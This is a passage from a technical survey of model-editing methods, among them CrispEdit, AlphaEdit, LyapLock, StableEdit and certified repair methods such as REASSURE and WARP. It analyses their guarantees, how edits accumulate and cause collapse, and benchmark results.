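where $D$ is now the average over the $n$ reference examples. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. $J_i$ describes how the outputs for example $i$ respond to each weight, and $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss bends as those outputs change. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives an estimated divergence of 0.5. The same change to the second gives 0.00005.

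CrispEdit edits by fine-tuning, but it removes the high-curvature directions from the gradient before every step. It ranks the eigenvectors of $G$ by curvature and removes the fewest that together account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total. Ikram and colleagues used $\gamma=0.7$ for zsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact. With $\gamma=0.7$, the remaining directions can still account for up to 30% of the total curvature, so an edit along them can still change the model's other behavior.

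$G$ is far too large to store, with $10^{16}$ entries for a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns. CrispEdit approximates it with an older technique called K-FAC, which replaces $G$ for each layer with two much smaller matrices. One measures how strongly the reference text uses each input direction, and the other measures how sensitive the predictions are to each output direction. The estimated curvature for a pair of input and output directions is the product of their values. If the input value is 10 and the output value is 0.0001, the product is only 0.001, and CrispEdit would probably allow the change. AlphaEdit would forbid it because it uses only the input value.

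### More freedom, weaker guarantee

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's permitted directions are a subset of CrispEdit's. Suppose an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta Wa=0$ for every reference input $a$. Then it cannot change any reference output, so $J_i\Delta w=0$ for each example, where $\Delta w$ is the same update written as one long vector. Therefore

$$G\,\Delta w=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_i\,(J_i\Delta w)=0.$$

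The converse need not hold, because $G$ can be flat in a direction even when moving in that direction changes the layer's outputs. The proof assumes exact null spaces for a single layer and the same reference data. In practice, both methods use approximate null spaces, so the proof does not show which method does less damage.

CrispEdit allows edits in more directions than AlphaEdit, but its guarantee is weaker. In AlphaEdit's exact null space, an update of any size leaves the layer's outputs on the reference keys unchanged. In the null space of $G$, this holds only approximately and only for small updates. For example, a model with one weight $w$ and output $w^2$ has zero slope at a starting value of $w=0$, so $G=0$ and the quadratic estimate of the harm is zero for every change in $w$. But moving the weight to 2 changes the output from 0 to 4.

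A local quadratic approximation is not a certificate. Ikram and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate shrinks faster than $\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ as the update gets smaller, but they do not bound the error numerically for an update of a given size. A certificate would need such a bound and would have to cover every input in a stated region, not just a reference set. K-FAC adds a further approximation, and $G$ changes as the weights move. In a small image-recognition experiment, they recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, but for batch edits to language models, they compute it once, before editing starts.

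### How much ability does CrispEdit preserve?

Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the edited models on five general benchmarks. They report an average loss of under 1%. The table shows their CounterFact results. To measure edit success, GPT-4o mini judged the model's freely generated answers. The last row uses teacher forcing.

| Test | Before editing | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
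|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 1.2% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5% | 47.4% | 69.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3% | 32.9% | 67.5% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 50.7% | 41.5% | 49.5% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.0% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.5% | 37.5% | 76.5% |
| Neighbouring facts | 89.4% | 69.1% | 55.2% |

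CrispEdit's average across the five general benchmarks fell by 0.8 percentage points after the CounterFact edits and by 0.4 after the zsRE edits. These averages combine gains and losses. On CounterFact, a three-point gain in mathematics offset most of a four-point loss in science. Ikram and colleagues used 200 examples per task, so a score near 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and neither change alone is strong evidence of a real effect.

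The last row is harder to dismiss. CrispEdit preserved general abilities much better than AlphaEdit but did worse on facts close to the edited ones. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.9% on the test of nearby facts, so the projection raised the score by only about seven points. The reference text may explain this. Random Wikipedia passages test general language ability well, but few will mention the neighbours of an edited subject. A method can therefore satisfy its constraint and still change facts that the reference set does not cover.

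The projection seems to be what preserves general abilities. After 3,000 zsRE edits, GSM8K accuracy was 50.0% without the projection, 57.5% with one based on ten reference samples, and 74.0% with one based on 50, about the same as before editing. The choice of $\gamma$ also matters. On CounterFact, $\gamma=0.5$ blocked too little, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 43.5%. With $\gamma=0.99$, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 76.5%, but edit success dropped from 79.4% to 51.6%.

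The "under 1%" result applies to Llama-3. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3,000 zsRE edits with CrispEdit lowered the average score on the five benchmarks by 6.7 points and the IFEval score from 48.3% to 32.8%. AlphaEdit lowered the model's scores far more, to 12.4% on IFEval and 2.0% on GSM8K.

### Small changes in weak directions

AlphaEdit and CrispEdit both look for directions in which a change should do little harm. Ren and colleagues argue that even a tiny change can be large compared with the signal a model normally carries in some directions. They collect a layer's outputs for $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and find the principal directions along which the outputs vary. If direction $k$ has singular value $\sigma_k$, the typical size of the signal along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. When an edit moves the output by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

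$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ inputs, a singular value of $10^{-5}$ and a change of $10^{-6}$, the typical signal is $10^{-5}/100=10^{-7}$. This gives $R=10$, so the edit moves the output by ten times its usual size in that direction. If the singular value were 100, the typical signal would be 1 and the same change would give $R=10^{-6}$.

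Ren and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. By the definition of $R_k$, a change of a given absolute size is relatively larger where the singular value is smaller. Whether this matters depends on how much of a real edit lands in weak directions and whether later layers respond to it, and the theorem settles neither question. Ren and colleagues say that a large $R_k$ does not directly imply a failure in behaviour.

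Ren and colleagues' measurements confirm that very weak directions exist. In most of the layers they list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest singular value was between about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, while the largest was in the hundreds or thousands. They call this "dimensional collapse", but the term fits the weakest directions better than the whole space, because the effective number of dimensions was still 75% to 80% of the total in five of the seven layers.

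After a single AlphaEdit edit, $R_k$ was above 1 in 99.98% of directions at layer 5. The average was 339, but about 99% of that came from one direction, where $R_k$ was 1.38 million. AlphaEdit's exact projection would make $R_k$ zero for inputs whose keys it fully protects, so values this high are surprising. MEMIT and ROME gave almost the same figures. At layer 10, all three methods moved the outputs by an average of 1.79, although they compute different updates. Ren and colleagues do not explain this match. It could mean that some of the measured change came from a source other than the edits, such as numerical precision.

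### Does a large relative change mean lost ability?

To relate $R_k$ to behaviour, Ren and colleagues made edits one after another and, at several points, compared the median $R_k$, averaged over the edited layers, with the model's performance. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 would mean that performance always fell as $R_k$ rose. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

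| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86* | −0.86* | −0.91* | −0.86* |
| MEMIT | −0.96* | −0.42 | −0.73* | −0.81* |
| WISE | −0.77* | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes were clearly correlated with worse performance. But the p-values imply only nine measurements per method. Accumulating edits could also raise $R_k$ while damaging the model in some other way, so the correlation doesn't show that larger changes cause the damage. Ren and colleagues left out MEND because its performance fell to zero too quickly to give a useful correlation.

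AlphaEdit shows no significant relationship. Ren and colleagues suggest that its projection may keep changes away from directions that matter for existing knowledge. CrispEdit's reasoning offers a related explanation, since a direction can have a large $R_k$ but almost no curvature if later layers barely respond to it. AlphaEdit is also the clearest case of large relative changes without a matching loss of ability. A single AlphaEdit edit raised $R_k$ above 1 in nearly every direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size and design, stayed close to its original accuracy on mathematics tests after 100 edits.

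## What happens after thousands of edits?

As edits accumulate over years of use, later edits can overwrite earlier ones, a problem researchers call forgetting. Together, the edits can also damage the model so much that it fails at ordinary language tasks, a problem known as collapse.

### Forgetting and collapse

Several groups had reported both problems by 2024. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues) cites studies in which reliability, generality and locality all eventually fell to zero. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, made in batches of 100. The scores follow CounterFact's usual rule, which only compares the probabilities of the old and new objects.

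| Editor | Edit prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.0% | 84.1% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 68.5% | 61.1% | 48.3% |
| MEMIT | 49.4% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.6% | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| LyapLock | 94.6% | 81.7% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score about 50% in every column, so the model edited with MEMIT had lost both the new facts and the old ones. On zsRE, where the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, MEMIT scored 0.0%. On six tests of language understanding and general knowledge, every editor except LyapLock reduced the model's scores to almost zero.

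The number of edits after which a model collapses varies between experiments. When Liu and colleagues applied CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed by about 2,000. But *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 20,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still recalled 86.1% of the new answers, while Mistral-7B recalled none.

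Some researchers tried to delay collapse by trimming each update after the editor computed it. RECT, for example, sets the less important entries of the update to zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such additions delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### Matching a batch edit one step at a time

The same model holds up far better when MEMIT makes all 10,000 edits in one calculation, so the number of edits can't be the whole problem. In a November 2026 analysis, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how sequential editors add up their updates, and derive an update that closes it.

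Write $W_0$ for the original matrix and $W_t=W_0+\Delta_t$ for the matrix after $t$ edits. Edit $t$ has key $k_t$ and residual $r_t$, and $M=\lambda C$ represents the old keys, as in MEMIT. The simplest sequential editor reapplies MEMIT's formula each time and ignores earlier edits:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+r_tk_t^\top\big(M+k_tk_t^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

More recent editors, including AlphaEdit, also use the keys of past edits as regularization, so that a new edit disturbs them less. The MEMIT version is

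$$W_t=W_{t-1}+r_tk_t^\top A_t^{-1},\qquad A_t=M+\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^\top.$$

A batch edit solves for everything at once and measures every residual against the original matrix, so $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$. With $B_t=\sum_{i\le t}r_ik_i^\top$, the batch solution is $\Delta_t=B_tA_t^{-1}$. One more edit adds $r_tk_t^\top$ to $B$ and $k_tk_t^\top$ to $A$. The previous solution satisfies $B_{t-1}=\Delta_{t-1}A_{t-1}=\Delta_{t-1}(A_t-k_tk_t^\top)$, and therefore

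$$\Delta_t=\big(\Delta_{t-1}A_t-\Delta_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top+r_tk_t^\top\big)A_t^{-1}=\Delta_{t-1}+\big(r_t-\Delta_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^\top A_t^{-1}.$$

This batch-equivalent update differs from the regularized one only in the term $\Delta_{t-1}k_t$, the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key. The update subtracts that change and adds only what is still missing.

A scalar example shows why this matters. Let every key be 1, let $M=1$, and let the target of every edit be the original output plus 1. The table gives the total change to the weight.

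| Edits | Past edits ignored | Past edits as regularization | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.49 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 0.9999 |

Only the batch-equivalent update settles at the wanted value. The other two keep adding a change that the weight has already made.

The example is a worst case because it holds the residual at 1. An editor could instead measure each residual against the current matrix, giving $v_t-W_{t-1}k_t = r_t-\Delta_{t-1}k_t$. For a fixed target value, the regularized update would then be identical to the batch-equivalent one. How much the methods differ in practice therefore depends on which version of the model is used to compute the residuals and target values.

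### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on the Frobenius norm $\|W_t\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They assume that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no residual is longer than $C_r$, and that the keys spread over every direction, so that every eigenvalue of the average of $kk^\top$ is at least some positive number $\alpha$. Under these assumptions, the norm can exceed its original value by at most the following amounts, where $m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$.

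| Sequential editor | Largest possible growth after $t$ edits |
|---|---|
| Past edits ignored | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt m}\,t$ |
| Past edits as regularization | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ |

If an editor ignores past edits, each new edit can add the same fixed amount, so the upper bound on the total grows linearly with the number of edits $t$. With regularization, $A_t$ grows as edits accumulate, and edit number $s$ can add at most $C_rC_k/(s\alpha)$. The bound on the total is therefore proportional to $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1t$, which grows like $\log t$. In the batch solution, $B_t$ can grow in proportion to $t$, but $A_t$ does too, so their growth cancels.

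The assumption about directions is demanding. A key in LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 components, so the keys from 10,000 edits cover at most 10,000 of the 14,336 directions. The constant limit therefore applies only to longer runs than the ones Liu and colleagues tested. If the old keys alone have to cover every direction, the same reasoning gives the batch-equivalent update a limit that grows as $\sqrt t$.

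Keys and residuals also may not stay bounded if an editor computes them from a model that earlier edits have damaged. Liu and colleagues note that both can grow along with the weights, and use this to reconcile their limits with the explosive growth they saw just before collapse. The batch-equivalent method avoids this feedback because it computes its keys and residuals from the original model.

### The test with 10,000 single edits

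Liu and colleagues then made 10,000 edits one at a time, using the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT on five layers of Qwen3-8B. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's most probable output. These are the CounterFact results, with accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU:

| Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality | MMLU | Weight norm, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
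| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 212 |

The model forgot slowly and did not collapse. On zsRE, reliability was 90.9% after the final edit. The weight norm in layer 4 was still rising, but by only 3 over the last thousand edits, compared with 7 between the 1,000th and 2,000th.

A locality of 11.3% means little without the unedited model's score. Liu and colleagues define locality as keeping the original output, which would give an unedited model 100%, but their results for LLaMA-3-8B don't fit that definition. SERAC doesn't change the base model's weights, and it failed on every edit in this test, so it should have behaved almost exactly like the unedited model, yet it scored 21.6%. The measure therefore seems to count correct answers to questions about neighbouring subjects, many of which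 the model could not answer even before editing.

By that reading, editing did little harm to LLaMA-3-8B. After 10,000 edits, the batch-equivalent form of AlphaEdit scored 92.5% on reliability, 71.4% on generality and 20.8% on locality, close to SERAC's locality score of 21.6%. GRACE also scored 21.6% on locality and had perfect reliability, but its generality was only 13.8%.

For Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues report no unedited score, so the effect of the first 1,000 edits is unknown. Over the next 9,000, locality accuracy fell by 2.5 points, a relative drop of 22%, while MMLU had a relative drop of less than 3%. The MMLU scores come in half-point steps, which suggests 200 questions, so the MMLU drop could easily be chance. As with CrispEdit, a stable benchmark score is weak evidence of locality.

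One practical limit on the equivalence to batch editing is rounding error. The figures above come from a version that recomputes $W_0+B_tA_t^{-1}$ from the original weights at every step, and they match the batch results exactly. The version that updates the previous matrix and its inverse accumulates errors, and its reliability ended at 81.2%. Liu and colleagues timed this less accurate version on LLaMA-3-8B, where it took 9 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 16 for MEMIT.

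Exact equivalence between batch and sequential editing also requires the layers to have independent editing targets. MEMIT's standard procedure doesn't meet this condition, because a change in one layer alters the keys and residuals of the next. With that procedure, batch editing reached 92.1% reliability and sequential editing reached 89.7%. Recomputing the target values from the current model raised sequential editing to 93.8%, so edits were not necessarily worse without exact equivalence.

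### LyapLock's limit on average damage

LyapLock limits the damage to old memories directly. After step $t$, the preservation loss $PL(t)=\|W_tK_0-V_0\|^2$ measures the error on a sample of old keys, and the editing loss $EL(t)$ measures the error on the new ones. The goal is to make the long-run average of $EL$ as small as possible while keeping

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}PL(t)\le D.$$

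Future edits are unknown, so LyapLock keeps a running tally $Z$ of how far the loss has exceeded $D$:

$$Z(t+1)=\max\big\{Z(t)+a\,(PL(t)-D),\ \sqrt D\big\},\qquad a=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt D}.$$

The basic form of the method minimises $EL(t)+aZ(t)\,PL(t)$ at each step. The tally $Z(t)$ starts at $\sqrt D$, which gives the two losses equal weight. If the preservation loss $PL(t)$ reaches $2D$, its weight rises from one to two at the next step, and another step at $2D$ raises it to three.

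Adding up the tally over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}PL(t)\le D+\frac{Z(T+1)}{aT}.$$

The constraint therefore holds if $Z$ grows more slowly than $T$. Wang and colleagues prove this implication, but they do not prove that $Z$ grows slowly enough. For the basic objective, that is easy to prove if the original weights' error on each new batch is bounded. The editor could always restore those weights, which would make $PL$ zero, so a large enough $Z$ forces the loss below $D$. But the version they tested also penalises errors on every past edit. That penalty can grow with the number of edits, so this argument no longer works.

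Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 60 times the preservation loss after one edit. The measured loss stayed within this limit for 10,000 edits, and LLaMA-3-8B still did well on the six general tests after 20,000. But its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.7% to 69.0% after 10,000 edits, so limiting the average error over a general sample of keys did not protect the facts closest to the edits.

### Running normalization

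UltraEdit and RLEdit can handle longer sequences than most editors, and both rescale their gradients using statistics from all the edits so far. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited matrix's output. It then subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation:

$$\tilde g=\frac{g-m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

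UltraEdit turns the result into a weight change using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large updates. RLEdit first passes the result through a small network.

Ma and colleagues found that early edits could help later ones. With normalization, the second half of a sequence went better when they ran the first half beforehand than when they skipped it. Their explanation is that each edit improves the estimate of the average gradient, a direction that all the edits share. An editor that doesn't remove this direction pushes the weights along it with every edit. Once the estimate is accurate, each update mostly reflects its own fact, and updates for unrelated facts are nearly perpendicular.

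They support this with a proof that rests on several assumptions:

- The edits are independent draws from one distribution.
- Gradients change smoothly as the weights change, and their variance has upper and lower limits.
- The distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly, with each step's drift shrinking faster than $1/t$.
- Certain fourth moments are finite.

Under these conditions, the error in the estimated mean shrinks towards zero and the expected size of each update stays bounded. The expected overlap between updates also vanishes when the facts are unrelated.

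The total change can keep growing even when each update is bounded. For example, ten thousand perpendicular updates of length 1 produce a total change of length 100. The assumption about drift is also hard to justify, because the proof shows that updates stay bounded but not that they shrink. Ma and colleagues checked this assumption by showing that their running estimates settled down, but a running average does so almost automatically because each new batch carries less weight than the last. Real edits may also not be independent, since an event such as a cabinet reshuffle produces a cluster of related edits.

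Ma and colleagues' ablation shows that normalization makes the updates large enough to work, but not that it prevents damage. After a long run of edits to Mistral-7B, StableEdit, their refinement of UltraEdit, recalled 78.9% of the new answers with normalization and 39.1% without it. They call the lower result a collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and without normalization the other scores barely moved from their original values, so the edits had not taken effect.

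StableEdit adds a short warm-up on other edits, so the running statistics are reliable from the start. It also uses full whitening, which rescales the gradient's components and removes correlations between them. After 500,000 edits from the WikiBigEdit benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 72.4% of the new answers with StableEdit and 69.0% with UltraEdit. StableEdit takes about 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 seconds for AlphaEdit.

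The specificity scores from these runs don't measure locality. With StableEdit, specificity rose from 38.9% before any editing to 53.8% after the 500,000 edits. On another benchmark it rose from 27.2% to 69.1%. A measure of whether answers stay the same could not rise above its starting value, so specificity here probably counts correct answers. The scores may have risen because the edits taught the model the expected style of answer, or facts related to the test questions.

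### Is there a ceiling on local edits?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that no editor can make many edits that are both general and local. Guo starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Suppose $n$ features share $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha=n/d$ greater than 1 (a different $\alpha$ from the one in the norm limits). Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so an edit that changes one feature's output by $\delta$ also changes another's by about $\|\delta\|/\sqrt d$.

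An editor can add a correction to cancel these side effects. But the correction would have to meet $n-1$ conditions with only $d-1$ free dimensions, so some interference must remain. Guo puts the average disturbance to another feature at no less than

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\|\delta\|\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big),$$

where $c$ reflects how strongly the features overlap. If $K$ edits of size $\eta$ each add this much, and the model can tolerate a total of $\tau$, the ceiling is

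$$K^*=\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses $d=4{,}096$, $c=1.10$, $\eta=0.87$, $\alpha=2.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, which gives about 13 edits.

Guo's experiments with ROME fit this prediction. On 5,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Llama-2 7B retained 90.8% of its facts after 10 edits and 58.1% after 50. The number of edits a model tolerated rose from about 5 in GPT-2 Small to 13 in Llama-2 7B, much closer to growth with $\sqrt d$ than with $d$. However, the match for Llama-2 7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo calibrated $\tau$ to the point where losses on TriviaQA became measurable.

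The prediction failed for MEMIT. Spreading edits over three layers should have raised the ceiling to about 38 edits, but retention was 90.4% after 15 edits and 83.7% after 25.

It is plausible that overlapping features cause some interference, but the step from one edit to many is weak. Guo's formula adds the disturbances in full, as if they all pushed in the same direction, but the proof assumes independent edits, whose disturbances would partly cancel. The combined disturbance from $K$ edits would then grow as $\sqrt K$. With the same numbers, that gives a ceiling of roughly 85 edits, which grows with $d$ rather than $\sqrt d$. The choice of $d$ is also questionable. Guo uses the width of the hidden vector, but the keys that ROME and MEMIT use are longer. In LLaMA-3-8B, the keys have 14,336 components, while the output has 4,096.

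The 10,000-edit results contradict a ceiling of 13 edits for all editors. By Guo's formula, 10,000 edits is nearly 800 times what Llama-2 7B can tolerate. Yet LLaMA-3-8B, which has the same hidden width, answered almost as many neighbouring questions correctly after 10,000 batch-equivalent edits as it did with SERAC. One likely reason is that Guo's calculation treats each edit separately, while the batch solution fits all the edits and the old keys together. The ceiling may apply better to repeated ROME edits than to superposition.

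LyapLock's 20.7-point loss on neighbouring facts and the decline in Qwen3-8B are still consistent with the milder claim that edits become harder to keep local as they accumulate, even though general test scores held up in both cases. The LLaMA-3-8B result could also hide damage. If the model answers only about a fifth of the neighbouring questions correctly before editing, a count of correct answers misses any change from one wrong answer to another.

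## Can an edit be proved to work on every input in a region?

Testing an edited model on a list of prompts doesn't show how it will behave on other prompts. A certificate is a proof that the edit works on every input in a stated region.

Guarantees differ in what they cover. If a model always picks its most probable next token, running it on 500 prompts shows only how it answers those 500. A proof over a continuous region covers infinitely many inputs, such as every image between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. A statistical bound limits how often failures occur but doesn't rule them out. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts all pass, the failure rate among prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but an untested prompt could still fail.

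ROME's guarantee covers only one key in one layer. Stronger proofs come from research on verifying small networks, where researchers usually call an edit a repair.

### Repair as a linear program

Many small networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use an example that, for $x$ between 0 and 2, comes down to

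$$N(x)=-\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ rises to 1, then stays at −1. Changing a weight inside a ReLU changes the slope of a piece and can also move a kink. For example, replacing $x-1$ with $2x-1$ moves the kink from 1 to 0.5. Because kinks can move, the output depends on the weights in a complicated way, and finding a repair is NP-hard even for one layer.

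Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the other computes the output. The repair changes only the second copy, so the kinks stay where they are, and the output at any given input is a linear function of the changes to one layer.

Suppose the output should lie between −1 and −0.8 at $x=0.5$, and between −0.2 and 0 at $x=1.5$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the weights on $x$ in the first and second ReLU, and $c$ the change to the constant in the second. The requirements become

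$$-1\le -0.5-0.5a\le -0.8,\qquad -0.2\le -1-1.5a+1.5b+c\le 0.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The smallest total change is $a=0.6$, $b\approx1.13$ and $c=0$. In general, the method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of the two-copy network that meets every requirement or proves that no such change exists.

The same idea extends to regions, because a straight piece stays within given limits if both its ends do. The output stays between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5 if it is within those limits at 0.5, at 1.5 and on both sides of the kink at 1. The smallest repair that meets these limits is $a=-0.2$. Point repairs work with almost any activation function, but region repairs require a piecewise-linear network.

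"Smallest" here refers to the change in weights, and a small change in weights can change the output a lot between the chosen points. The first repair above lowers the output just below $x=1$ from about −1 to −1.6, and the output then jumps to −0.47 just above $x=1$. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticize the method for creating such jumps.

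Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and 752 images that such networks often get wrong. They tried to repair the network by changing a single layer, testing ten layers in turn. The method found a repair that corrected every image for seven layers, proved that none existed for two, and ran out of time on one. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13.4 for fine-tuning all the weights.

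Their region repairs used smaller networks. For a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters, they proved that 100 images would keep the right label at every level of fog between clear and fully fogged. On other foggy images, which the proof did not cover, accuracy rose from 19.5% to as much as 65.5%. They also repaired a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The network takes five inputs, but the method for finding the kinks worked in at most two dimensions on networks of this size, so they proved the safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space, not on the whole five-dimensional region.

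### Patches that stay local

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network to its output. The patch covers the whole linear region around a faulty input, which is the set of inputs that activate the same ReLUs as the faulty one.

In an example adapted from their paper, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)+\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2).$$

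At $(0.9, 0.9)$ the network outputs 2.6. Both ReLUs are active at this point, so $f(x)=3x_1+x_2-1$ throughout its linear region, which reaches a maximum of 3 at $(1,1)$. Adding $p(x)=-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ lowers the maximum to 2. A linear program finds a correction like this by minimizing the largest change to the output anywhere in the region.

Applied everywhere, $p$ would also change inputs that were already fine. REASSURE therefore builds a support function $g$ that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. The patch is

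$$h(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(p(x)+Kg(x)-K\big)-\text{ReLU}\big(-p(x)+Kg(x)-K\big),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as $|p(x)|$ for every possible input. Where $g=1$, the $K$ terms cancel and $h=p$. Where $g=0$, both ReLUs receive a number no greater than zero, so $h=0$.

For ReLU networks, Fu and Li prove several properties:

- Soundness: the repaired network meets the requirement throughout the repaired region.
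- Completeness: the method always finds a repair.
- Limited side effects: if $g$ falls off steeply enough, linear regions that don't touch the repaired one stay exactly the same, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it.
- Minimality: no other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change in output.

REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after repair with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. Fu and Li also repaired 50 images in a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. They attached the patch near the end of the network to keep the calculation manageable. The repair is therefore no longer guaranteed to be local for images, because two very different images can produce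 similar vectors in a late layer.

### How large a network can provable repair handle?

Another approach is to retrain first and look for a proof afterwards. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) searches for inputs that break a rule, retrains the network with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats until the search finds no more. A separate verifier then tries to prove that none remain. This worked in 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases, now with all five inputs free to vary. Six of the others ran out of time, and in two the verifier could neither prove the rule nor find a violation. It also succeeded in all 100 cases on a digit classifier and 88 of 100 on a small colour-image classifier. Unlike REASSURE, SpecRepair is not guaranteed to find a repair.

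Later methods do not add parts to the network. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair whole regions by changing only the existing parameters. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, extend region repair to versions of the language model BERT that classify text as positive or negative.

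*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also repairs BERT classifiers. It changes a 768-by-768 matrix just before the final layer, subject to two conditions: each misclassified sentence must get the right label by a set margin, and each sentence in a protected set must keep its label. Both conditions held for every sentence in all four experiments, which corrected between 47 and 108 sentences each. The calculation uses a linear approximation, so the algorithm runs the repaired network to check the result and doesn't stop until every sentence passes. The proof relies on this check, so it covers only the sentences checked. On other sentences that the model had classified correctly before the repair, accuracy fell from 100% to between 83.8% and 92.7%.

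WARP certifies a region around each corrected sentence's vector at the input to the repaired layer. If the vector moves by less than a computed radius, the label can't change. The radius is very conservative, since in random tests the first label changes appeared only at 25 to 400 times that distance. It is also of little use for rewordings, because checking whether a reworded sentence falls within the radius requires running it through the model, which already reveals the label.

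*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the largest in this line of work, so that their gradients meet strict conditions. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. A condition on gradients can control which words influence an answer, but it doesn't determine what the answer is.

Repair is also hard in theory, because it requires deciding whether some choice of weights works for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places this problem in a complexity class widely believed to be harder than NP, even when the weights can take only finitely many values, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. The paper points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result. A proof about the unrounded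 weights may not apply to the rounded network that people run.

### Certified mechanistic edits

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, certify what an edit does to a model's behaviour. They train small networks with two skills, remove skill A and try to prove that skill B survives. In the smallest network, skill B is to give a positive output when the second input is above 0.5. Skill A counts as removed if its output is zero or negative for every input in a region where it used to be positive. Skill B counts as preserved if its output is still positive where it should be and not positive where it shouldn't be.

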